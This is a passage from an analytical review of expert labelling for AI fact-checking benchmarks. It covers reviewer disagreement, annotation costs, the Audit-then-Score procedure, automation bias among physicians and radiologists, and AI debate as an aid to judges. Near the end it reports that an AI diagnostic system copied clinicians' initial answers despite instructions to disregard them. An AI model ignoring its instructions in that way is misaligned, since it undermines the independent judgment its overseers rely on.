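Gartlehner and colleagues found that a single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies, while a pair missed only 3%. But the pair also kept more irrelevant ones, correctly discarding 68.7% of irrelevant abstracts compared with 79.2% for a single reviewer. We would expect this if an abstract stays in whenever either reviewer votes to keep it. If 5% of abstracts were relevant, adding the second reviewer would lower the share of correct decisions from about 80% to 70%, while preventing most of the misses. That tradeoff is worthwhile in screening, because a later step removes the irrelevant studies but nobody goes back for the missing ones.

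The two reviewers must also have often misjudged the same abstracts, because if their errors had been independent, the pair would have correctly discarded only about 63% of the irrelevant ones.

The equivalent rule for claims would be to mark a claim as unsupported if either of two specialists does. Suppose each specialist passes 95% of true claims and catches 54% of errors, one of the combinations that fit the DeepFact results. If the specialists' mistakes are independent, together they catch 79% of errors, and accuracy on DeepFact's ordinary claims rises from 84% with one specialist to 87% with two. If each passes only 85% of true claims and catches 56% of errors, together they catch 81%, but accuracy falls from 77% to 75% because they mark so many true claims as unsupported.

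Screening by one person takes about 60% less time than screening by two, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. Two reviewers therefore need about 2.5 times as many hours as one. The time more than doubles probably because they also have to settle their disagreements.

An average can hide large differences between people. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from none to 58%. A second reviewer is therefore partly a safeguard against a careless first one. The paper also cites an analysis in which single screening substantially changed a review's conclusions in three of six cases, and another study that found no change.

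### Two people extracting the same data

After screening, reviewers copy numbers from each study into a standard form. In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In double extraction, two people filled in the form independently and then settled their differences. In single extraction, one person filled it in and another verified it. Both methods used two people, so the comparison tested whether it matters that the second person starts from scratch.

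*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports a trial in which single data extraction led to more errors than double extraction, with a relative difference of 21.7%, but double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The two methods agreed on only 28% of the data. The errors still had little effect on the final results, since neither method's pooled estimates differed significantly from the reference in any of six meta-analyses. The trial involved only four extractors, and its reference data came from one reviewer whose work a statistician had verified, so those data may have contained errors too.

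A larger trial found that many errors remain after a second person checks the data. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 participants extract data on side effects from published trials, then cross-check their work in pairs. Cross-checking reduced the error rate per study from 64.7% to 44.9% for drug trials and from 59.9% to 39.5% for non-drug trials. Tang and colleagues suggest considering a third extractor. If errors were independent and a trial ended up wrong only when all three people made an error, they would still get about 27% of the drug trials wrong.

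These reviewers all had the right document. Claim checkers also have to find it, which could make a second person either more or less useful. Two specialists may find different papers and correct each other, or they may type similar words into the same search engine and miss the same paper.

### The price of three labels

Projects pay very different rates for expert time. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, hired two experts with master's degrees in law through a Chinese annotation service. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used three contractors for each item, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of AI judges, also used three annotators for each item that needed human judgment, and recruited specialists in mathematics and 30 college-level subjects through the company Surge AI.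 *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal work, some from large American law firms and the rest through the company Snorkel AI. The *JudgmentBench* figures are estimates of what the lawyers' time was worth.

The last two columns of the table show each rate applied to a hypothetical project with 600 claims, assuming each label takes 30 minutes. One label per claim would take 300 hours.

| Project | Hourly rate | One expert per claim | Three experts per claim |
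|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | $15 | $4,500 | $13,500 |
| Huang and colleagues | About $30 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | $35 | $10,500 | $31,500 |
| *JudgmentBench*, Snorkel AI lawyers | $125 | $37,500 | $112,500 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | $250 | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| *JudgmentBench*, law-firm lawyers | $1,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Every total would be 43% lower if each claim took 17 minutes, the estimated average for DeepFact's first round. But the totals leave out recruitment, training and agency fees, and the work of settling disagreements. If the experts disagreed on a fifth of the claims, an adjudicator spending half an hour on each of those would need another 60 hours.

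Some projects pay by the item instead. *ReportLogic* (2026) had three annotators compare each pair of long reports and paid about $28 per annotated instance. If each annotator received that amount, a pair cost about $84, not counting the expert adjudicator's time.

A large developer can afford three experts. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Thomson* that developing their model for legal, tax and journalistic work cost about $40 million. The $225,000 for three labels per claim at Yasunaga and colleagues' rate would be about 0.6% of that, but at least half the cost of the final training run, which Chen, Parker and colleagues put at under $450,000. For a university group, even the extra $18,000 at DeepFact's rate could be a serious obstacle.

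The money for a second and third expert could also go toward labeling more claims. Three labels on 600 claims cost as much as one label on 1,800 claims, and the earlier calculations showed that labeling more claims is usually better for ranking verifiers. A project that wants to publish reliable individual labels, or train on them, has more reason to pay for the extra experts.

Paying a higher rate doesn't guarantee better labels. None of these projects tested whether a specialist at $250 an hour is more accurate than one at $30, and the rates surely depend on local wages and on what people could earn elsewhere. In a study that Mathes and colleagues describe, data extractors with minimal, moderate and substantial experience had median error rates of 24.3%, 26.4% and 25.4%. In another study, experienced methodologists agreed on 61% of trials and PhD students agreed on 46%. Experience may make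 people more consistent without making them more accurate, though the two studies measured different groups on different material.

### Finding a second specialist in the same niche

Even a well-funded project may not find enough qualified people. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level annotators reports on language models. Some annotators specialised in reinforcement learning and others in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Outsiders would call them all experts on language models, but each group was often slower and less accurate on the other's subject. Expertise can also go out of date. Someone who has moved from retrieval to AI agents might not know the latest retrieval papers.

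A project on language models could probably find a second expert on retrieval. Finding one is harder when the question concerns one antibiotic-resistance gene in one kind of soil, and harder still when the answer is based on someone's unpublished laboratory work. The few people who qualify may be busy, or they may have worked together and hold the same views.

A poorly matched second annotator can raise agreement without improving the labels. This happened in the pilot, where such annotators often deferred to the first specialist or settled on the same surface-level judgment. For example, suppose the first specialist is right on 80% of claims and the second, working alone, would be right on 65%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 59% of claims, and 88% of the agreed labels are correct. If the second annotator instead copies the first on half of the claims, agreement rises to almost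 80%, but only 83% of the agreed labels are correct. The second annotator also corrects half as many of the first specialist's mistakes.

Hiding the first expert's label keeps a second expert from copying it. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, annotators could not see each other's labels or those of the AI judges. But two annotators can still independently accept the same superficial reading. Letting annotators decline a claim helps prevent this, if they know the limits of their knowledge. In *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators looked for the first mistake in AI-written solutions to science and logic problems and could skip any problem they felt unqualified to judge.

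The pilot's findings are observations without figures, and the HealthBench analysis somewhat contradicts them, since physicians grading cases in their own specialty disagreed as often as other physicians did. But that finding is about agreement, and on a different task, so it doesn't refute the pilot. Researchers could settle this by giving the same items with known answers to specialists in the exact topic and specialists in a neighbouring one.

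Using more experts per item is easier when the items need less specialised knowledge or no search. In *DRBench Pro*, ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and a grading criterion. Each pair received two independent labels, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Agreement before adjudication was high, with a kappa of 0.841. The annotators had the report in front of them and a criterion that specified what to look for, whereas DeepFact's specialists had to search the literature.

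### Mistakes that cause no disagreement

Many projects save money by reviewing only the items on which annotators disagree. Cecil and Freedman show how much this can miss. They split chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers then checked these for factual errors. At least two people checked 1,741 of the sections that contained claims. They disagreed about 402 and agreed about the other 1,339, but they agreed that there was an error in only six.

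Cecil and Freedman then asked the language model GPT-5 to look for errors. It flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had reported an error, though some of those had only one annotator. They added these to the 402 disputed sections and 43 others, and sent all 834 to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers.

The medical experts found errors in about 703 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers in about 629. Only GPT-5 had flagged 389 of these sections. Even if the medical experts found errors in all of the other 445, they must have found errors in at least 258 of the 389. For the fact-checkers, the minimum is 184. A project that reviewed only disagreements between its annotators would not have reviewed any of these labels.

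GPT-5 may have missed some errors too. Of the 43 other sections, 35 came from answers to prompts designed to introduce an error, yet neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported one. Well over a thousand sections had raised no suspicion and nobody adjudicated them, so the number of errors in those is unknown.

The adjudicators' verdicts are also imperfect. They knew they were reviewing possible errors, although they judged each section before reading the comments about it. When two people adjudicated the same section, they agreed 81% of the time if both were medical experts, 67% if both were fact-checkers, and 73% if there was one of each.

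DeepFact's known-answer items show the same limit more precisely. Huang and colleagues had specialists reconsider claims on which the first AI agent disagreed with them. The specialists had been wrong on 56 of the 143 items. The agent was also wrong on 16 of those, and the specialists corrected none of the 16 in that round. Reviewing disputes with that agent could therefore fix at most 40 of their 56 mistakes (71%), however well they judged the evidence.

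Reviewing only some disputes saves work but corrects fewer labels. In a replay of the same data, Huang and colleagues applied the specialists' revisions to only a random share of the disputes. After one round, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 66.4% with a quarter of the disputes, 72.0% with half, and 80.4% with all of them.

### Cheaper designs compared

To compare ways to use a limited number of extra labels, suppose a specialist mislabels 120 of 600 claims. A second specialist would mislabel 60 of the same claims and 60 others, so the two would disagree on 120 claims. A third person would settle every dispute correctly. Each label or ruling takes half an hour.

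| Design | Extra expert hours | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Second label on all 600 claims | 360 | 60 |
| Second label on 100 random claims | 60 | 10 |
| Second label on 150 doubtful claims, which include half the wrong labels | About 95 | 30 |
| 100 hidden known-answer items | 50 | 0 |

Even the most expensive design leaves 60 wrong labels, because the two specialists make the same mistake on those claims and no dispute arises.

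Relabelling only the doubtful claims corrects about twice as many labels per hour as relabelling everything, provided the first specialist's doubts predict their mistakes. If they don't, relabelling the 150 doubtful claims is no better than relabelling 150 random ones, and the second specialist corrects about 15 labels. The DeepFact specialists were highly confident in their labels, which suggests that self-reported doubt may be a poor predictor of mistakes on hard claims.

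Projects can also choose which claims get a second label by how much a mistake would matter. This doesn't find more errors, but it finds the most harmful ones. According to Mathes and colleagues, Cochrane's standards treat double extraction as particularly important for a trial's outcomes, which directly affect a review's conclusions, but don't require it for descriptive details of the study. The equivalent in a research report would be to get a second label for the few claims that support the main conclusion.

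Hidden known-answer items can expose a problem that agreement hides, though they don't correct any labels. The two specialists in the example agree on 80% of claims. If their errors were independent, each would be about 89% accurate, but 100 well-chosen known-answer items would put the figure near 80%, give or take eight points. The items also take fairly little work to make. Huang and colleagues only had to confirm that their change had made a sentence false, which is much easier than verifying a sentence from scratch.

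Auditing a random sample corrects few labels directly, but reviewers can apply what they learn to the whole dataset. Phan and colleagues first audited 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam to find which kinds tended to be imprecise, including open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and questions from contributors whose submissions had often failed review. They then removed or revised similar questions in the rest of the dataset and audited a new sample of 300, which produced the 15.4% disagreement rate. They give no rate for the first sample, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

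### Letting the experts discuss

Experts can also label independently and then exchange reasons. Sun and colleagues used three annotators per solution. When the three disagreed, each saw the others' answers and reasons and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their answers. Unlike a simple vote, written reasons give an annotator who alone has noticed something a chance to persuade the others. They also make it clear whether a disagreement is about the facts or the rules.

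The discussion starts only after a disagreement, so it can't help when all three annotators make the same mistake. Sun and colleagues could catch some of these shared mistakes because they knew the correct final answer to each problem. They discarded any solution that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators had found no mistake. Factual claims rarely come with such an independent check.

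They also discarded solutions on which no two annotators agreed after both rounds. The two exclusions together removed about 15% of the material. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but the dataset has fewer of the cases experts find hardest. A verifier's score on it may therefore overstate how well the verifier handles difficult material.

Clearer instructions can make some discussions unnecessary. Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions and to ignore ambiguous or subjective faults. All three annotators then gave the same verdict on 75% of items, up from 61% in the pilots. This instruction is sensible for judging whether an answer is broadly correct. But under the DeepFact rules, it could raise agreement by teaching everyone to overlook small errors that should change the verdict.

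To find shared mistakes, someone has to re-examine claims that nobody disputes. In the 600-claim example, the two specialists agree on 480 claims, and 60 of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 60 of these claims would contain seven or eight wrong labels. At two hours each, checking the sample would take 120 hours, or $3,600 at DeepFact's rate. If such a check found no errors in a dataset, its makers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed labels were wrong. But the new reviewers need more time or better evidence than the first two had, or they will probably make the same mistakes.

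## Experts as judges of evidence gathered by AI

One way to give experts better evidence is to have an AI verifier search for it and let them judge what it finds. Huang and colleagues tried this with the DeepFact specialists, using a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Over three rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The reason for this improvement matters because, in other experiments, wrong AI advice has led doctors to abandon correct answers.

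### How Audit-then-Score works

The procedure starts with claims that experts have already labelled on their own. A new verifier then goes through five steps:

1. The verifier judges every claim, using the claim and its report but not the current gold label.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits its verdict with a written rationale and the evidence it found.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert or another AI system, compares this rationale with the one behind the current label. The auditor accepts the challenge if the new evidence or reasoning is stronger.
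4. The dataset's maintainers change the label for every accepted challenge and release the result as a new version.
5. They score the verifier against the new labels.

The order of the last two steps can change a score a lot. For example, if a verifier disagrees with 100 of 621 labels and the auditor accepts 60 of its challenges, the verifier scores 84% against the old labels and 94% against the new ones.

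The specialists audited three verifiers: the general-purpose AI agent SmolAgents and two versions of DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own verifier. The minutes per claim in the table are estimates based on the published shares of expert time and the earlier average of 25 minutes per claim across all rounds.

| Round | Verifier | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Minutes per claim | Accuracy on known-answer items |
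|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 17 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 9 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 5 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 5 | 90.9% |

All three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first round of labelling. Amazon Science attributes the improvement to the task being easier, because an auditor compares two concrete cases while a labeller starts from scratch.

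### What the specialists did with the AI's verdicts

Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of the first audit, which converts into these counts for the 143 known-answer items:

| Specialist alone | AI agent | Items | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists adopted the agent's verdict 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their own 83% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong. Both rates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 65% to 90% and 63% to 93%, respectively.

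The specialists reached 115 correct verdicts. They would have stayed at 87 if they had ignored the agent, and reached 104 if they had always deferred to it or 127 if they had judged every dispute correctly. This is good evidence that they weighed the agent's case rather than just deferring to it.

The 16 shared mistakes gave them no dispute to audit, so all of those labels stayed wrong.

Most known-answer items are false, so specialists could also have improved just by becoming more suspicious. The final totals do show that they caught more errors. They were right on 130 items, of which at most 23 were true claims, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors and missed at most 13, down from at least 33. The totals show much less about the true claims, of which the specialists could have accepted anywhere from 10 to all 23.

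### Fewer disputes, two auditors and AI auditors

Huang and colleagues carried their replay, in which specialists audit only a random share of the disputes, through all three rounds.

| Share of disputes audited | After first audit | After second audit | After third audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

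Auditing three quarters of the disputes left only two fewer items correct by the end than auditing all of them. Auditing half of them for three rounds gave the same accuracy as auditing all of them for two rounds. The replay reuses decisions that the specialists made while auditing every dispute, so it can't show whether they would have judged better with fewer disputes and more time for each.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if the specialist and an AI auditor both accepted the challenge. This rule raised accuracy after the second audit to about 88% but lowered accuracy after the third from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one item. Requiring both to agree blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out.

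In another test, AI systems replaced the specialists. Each of the three verifiers first worked alone to judge the items with known answers, then audited the verdicts of the other two. In every pairing, the verdicts were more accurate after the audit than before it. It made little difference whether the stronger system audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

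They plan to have AI auditors make most future updates and experts do periodic checks. The test gives this plan some support, but two of the three systems were the same software running on different models, so if the search method misses a paper with one model, it may well miss it with the other.

### A second look or better evidence

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better auditors than labellers. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the specialists also had more time and returned to the same claims several times. The researchers describe no comparison group that re-examined its labels without AI help.

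A second look could in principle account for much of the first gain. The specialists' initial score is consistent with passing 95% of true claims and catching 54% of planted errors when working alone. At those rates, if they rechecked everything just as thoroughly, made independent mistakes and marked a claim as unsupported whenever either check faulted it, they would score about 81%, close to the 80.4% they reached after the first audit.

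People who recheck their own work probably repeat many of their mistakes, and the first audit took only a third as long as the original labelling. A study of doctors also suggests that reconsidering is not enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

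The physicians' first answer was wrong in 215 of 736 cases. The AI was right in 171 of these, and the physicians corrected 110 of them. In the other 44 they had the same chance to reconsider, and the published counts imply they corrected none. This is the same pattern as in DeepFact, but here the physicians reviewed every question. The evidence isn't decisive, because questions that both a physician and an AI get wrong are probably harder, and a wrong suggestion may discourage further thought. Chanda and colleagues say their design can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of reconsidering.

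A direct test would divide the disputed claims among three groups of specialists. The first would get only extra time, the second would also learn that someone disputes the label, and the third would see the AI's evidence as well. The second group is needed to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of knowing about the dispute. In DeepFact's first audit, the agent was right in 40 of the 63 disputes over known-answer items, so the dispute alone would have given a specialist good reason to doubt the label.

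### Labels that move towards the verifier

The first round used SmolAgents and the last two used DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels include corrections proposed by these two verifiers but by no others. This can favour DeepFact-Eval, just as other audits of disagreements with one system can favour that system. Specialists who found DeepFact-Eval's rationales persuasive may have adopted its standards, such as how strictly to interpret a vague claim.

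Huang and colleagues then scored several rival verifiers on the finished labels without letting them challenge any. They justify this by noting that no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items, but a weaker system can still be right about particular claims. GPT-Researcher scored 69.1%, so it disagreed with about 192 labels. If specialists had sided with it on a fifth of those, its score would have risen by about six points, and DeepFact-Eval's score would have fallen for each overturned label it had agreed with. DeepFact-Eval's lead of 14.3 points would have shrunk but probably not disappeared.

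The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can tune labels to a verifier's style of reasoning or search, and they propose safeguards. Maintainers monitor accuracy on hidden items with known answers. Experts audit the dataset again once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, or about 47 of its 944 claims. Each release has a version number and a list of changes, and anyone comparing systems over time has to use one frozen version or rescore the old outputs. A new verifier triggers an audit only if it outperforms the current labels on the known-answer items.

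Versioning lets anyone who compares releases see drift. The known-answer items protect less well against it, because most are sentences with a planted error, while drift is more likely on broad or ambiguous claims that have no known answer. The researchers also showed the items to the specialists at the end of the project, so future checks with the same people will need new items. Experts who re-audit the labels while reading the verifier's rationales may be persuaded again by the same flawed argument.

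Blinding would be a stronger check, and Huang and colleagues used it on SciFact. For 17 disputes, they gave experts two cases without saying which came from the dataset and which from the AI verifier, DeepFact-Eval. The experts weren't confident enough to decide seven of the disputes. In the other ten, they preferred the dataset's case six times and DeepFact-Eval's four times. So experts don't always side with the AI when they can't tell which case is its own, and seeing both cases doesn't always let them decide.

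### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists have resisted wrong advice much less than the DeepFact specialists did. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

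| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated and that its ten correct suggestions were there to establish its credibility. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have a reason to trust a system that then fails. But people would also have a reason to trust a good verifier, because it is right most of the time.

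*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unmodified advice from ChatGPT, and the others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, though about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

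Wrong advice can also affect where experts look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A claim checker who sees a verifier's "supported" verdict before reading the sources might also search less carefully for false details.

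Experts also sometimes reject correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore such advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The DeepFact specialists kept a wrong verdict in eight of the 40 cases where the agent was right.

Whether an audit improves labels depends on how often experts reject right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how accurate the verifier is. The next table illustrates how one audit would change specialists' accuracy, assuming that they are 84% accurate alone (one of the earlier estimates for ordinary claims) and that their errors are independent of the verifier's. It uses the reliance rates from DeepFact's first audit and those of Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who adopted right advice in 64% of cases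 and resisted wrong advice in 65%.

| Reliance rates | Verifier 69% accurate | Verifier 87% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact specialists | +4 points | +9 points |
| Physicians | −2 points | +5 points |

The two verifier accuracies are roughly those of SmolAgents and the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval on the final labels. The gain of almost 20 points in DeepFact's first audit depended on the specialists being wrong on 39% of the items. When experts are usually right, a mediocre verifier has many more chances to mislead them than to correct them, so maintainers should probably not send its challenges to experts.

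### What helps experts resist wrong advice

The DeepFact specialists gave their own verdicts first, could read the agent's evidence, and knew that both they and the agent made mistakes. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first and saw evidence, but the researchers did not tell them in the invitations that some of the AI's answers were wrong. The physicians kept 65% of their right answers, while the DeepFact specialists kept 83%. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, and had a heatmap instead of written sources. They gave the right answer in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was misleading.

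This ordering fits the idea that all three conditions help, but the studies also differed in other ways. The physicians spent less than two minutes on each question, while the specialists had about nine minutes for each dispute. The difference between 83% and 65% could be due to chance, since it comes from 23 decisions in one study and 48 in the other. Experiments that vary one condition at a time are better evidence, but their results are mixed.

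Visible evidence helps experts only if they can tell whether it supports the answer. When physicians had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's passages supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad passages at random, and some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because the AI's answer had already convinced them. Even so, a source that is on topic but doesn't prove the claim seems especially dangerous. A citation to the CHEK2 abstract could therefore do more harm than no citation.

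People also don't always look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants decided whether to rely on an AI system's fact-checks, with the underlying documents one click away. Most named the documents as their most useful source, but they used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. These participants were not specialists. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. This is a reason for a verifier to quote the exact passage and name the part of the claim it refutes, so that the expert has something small and specific to check.

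The same summary reports that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but a randomised trial of 70 clinicians found no clear benefit from doing so. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first with others who worked through the case before seeing it. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, against 75% without AI. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but the clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

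The AI in that trial was more accurate than the clinicians, so following it would usually have helped. An independent first verdict protects experts mainly against wrong advice, which this AI rarely gave. It is also useful as data, because without it nobody can tell whether the expert learned from the AI or was misled by it.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the clinicians, despite instructions to disregard their answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. Audit-then-Score avoids this problem because the verifier judges each claim without seeing the expert's label.

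General warnings seem to protect experts only weakly. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output, and the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and rating that averaged the judgments of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and a light based on other models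 will fail when all the models make the same mistake.

Experience helps too, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still gave the wrong category in more than half of the misleading cases. How often readers correct the AI also depends on the kind of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second human reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

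### Hearing both sides

An expert auditing a challenge reads the verifier's case for one side. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, so each system can at least try to rebut the other's misleading arguments.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read three short rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

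The gain is statistically significant, but guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges answering correctly, which is too few to show that they ended up better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

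*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Debate had less consistent effects on Carro and colleagues' AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An AI auditor that handles one kind of dispute well may therefore do worse when both sides argue skilfully.

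Neither study used specialists as judges. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people without expertise in the topics, and the COVID-19 study recruited people based on their prior beliefs. A specialist can check an argument against the literature and so might have less need for an opposing advocate. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

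Trying debate within Audit-then-Score would be fairly cheap. For each dispute, a second AI system could look for the best evidence in favour of the current label, and the specialist would read both cases without knowing which one the verifier wrote. The known-answer items would show whether specialists abandoned right verdicts less often than in DeepFact's first audit, where they abandoned four out of 23. Detecting even a halving of that rate would require a few hundred such disputes.
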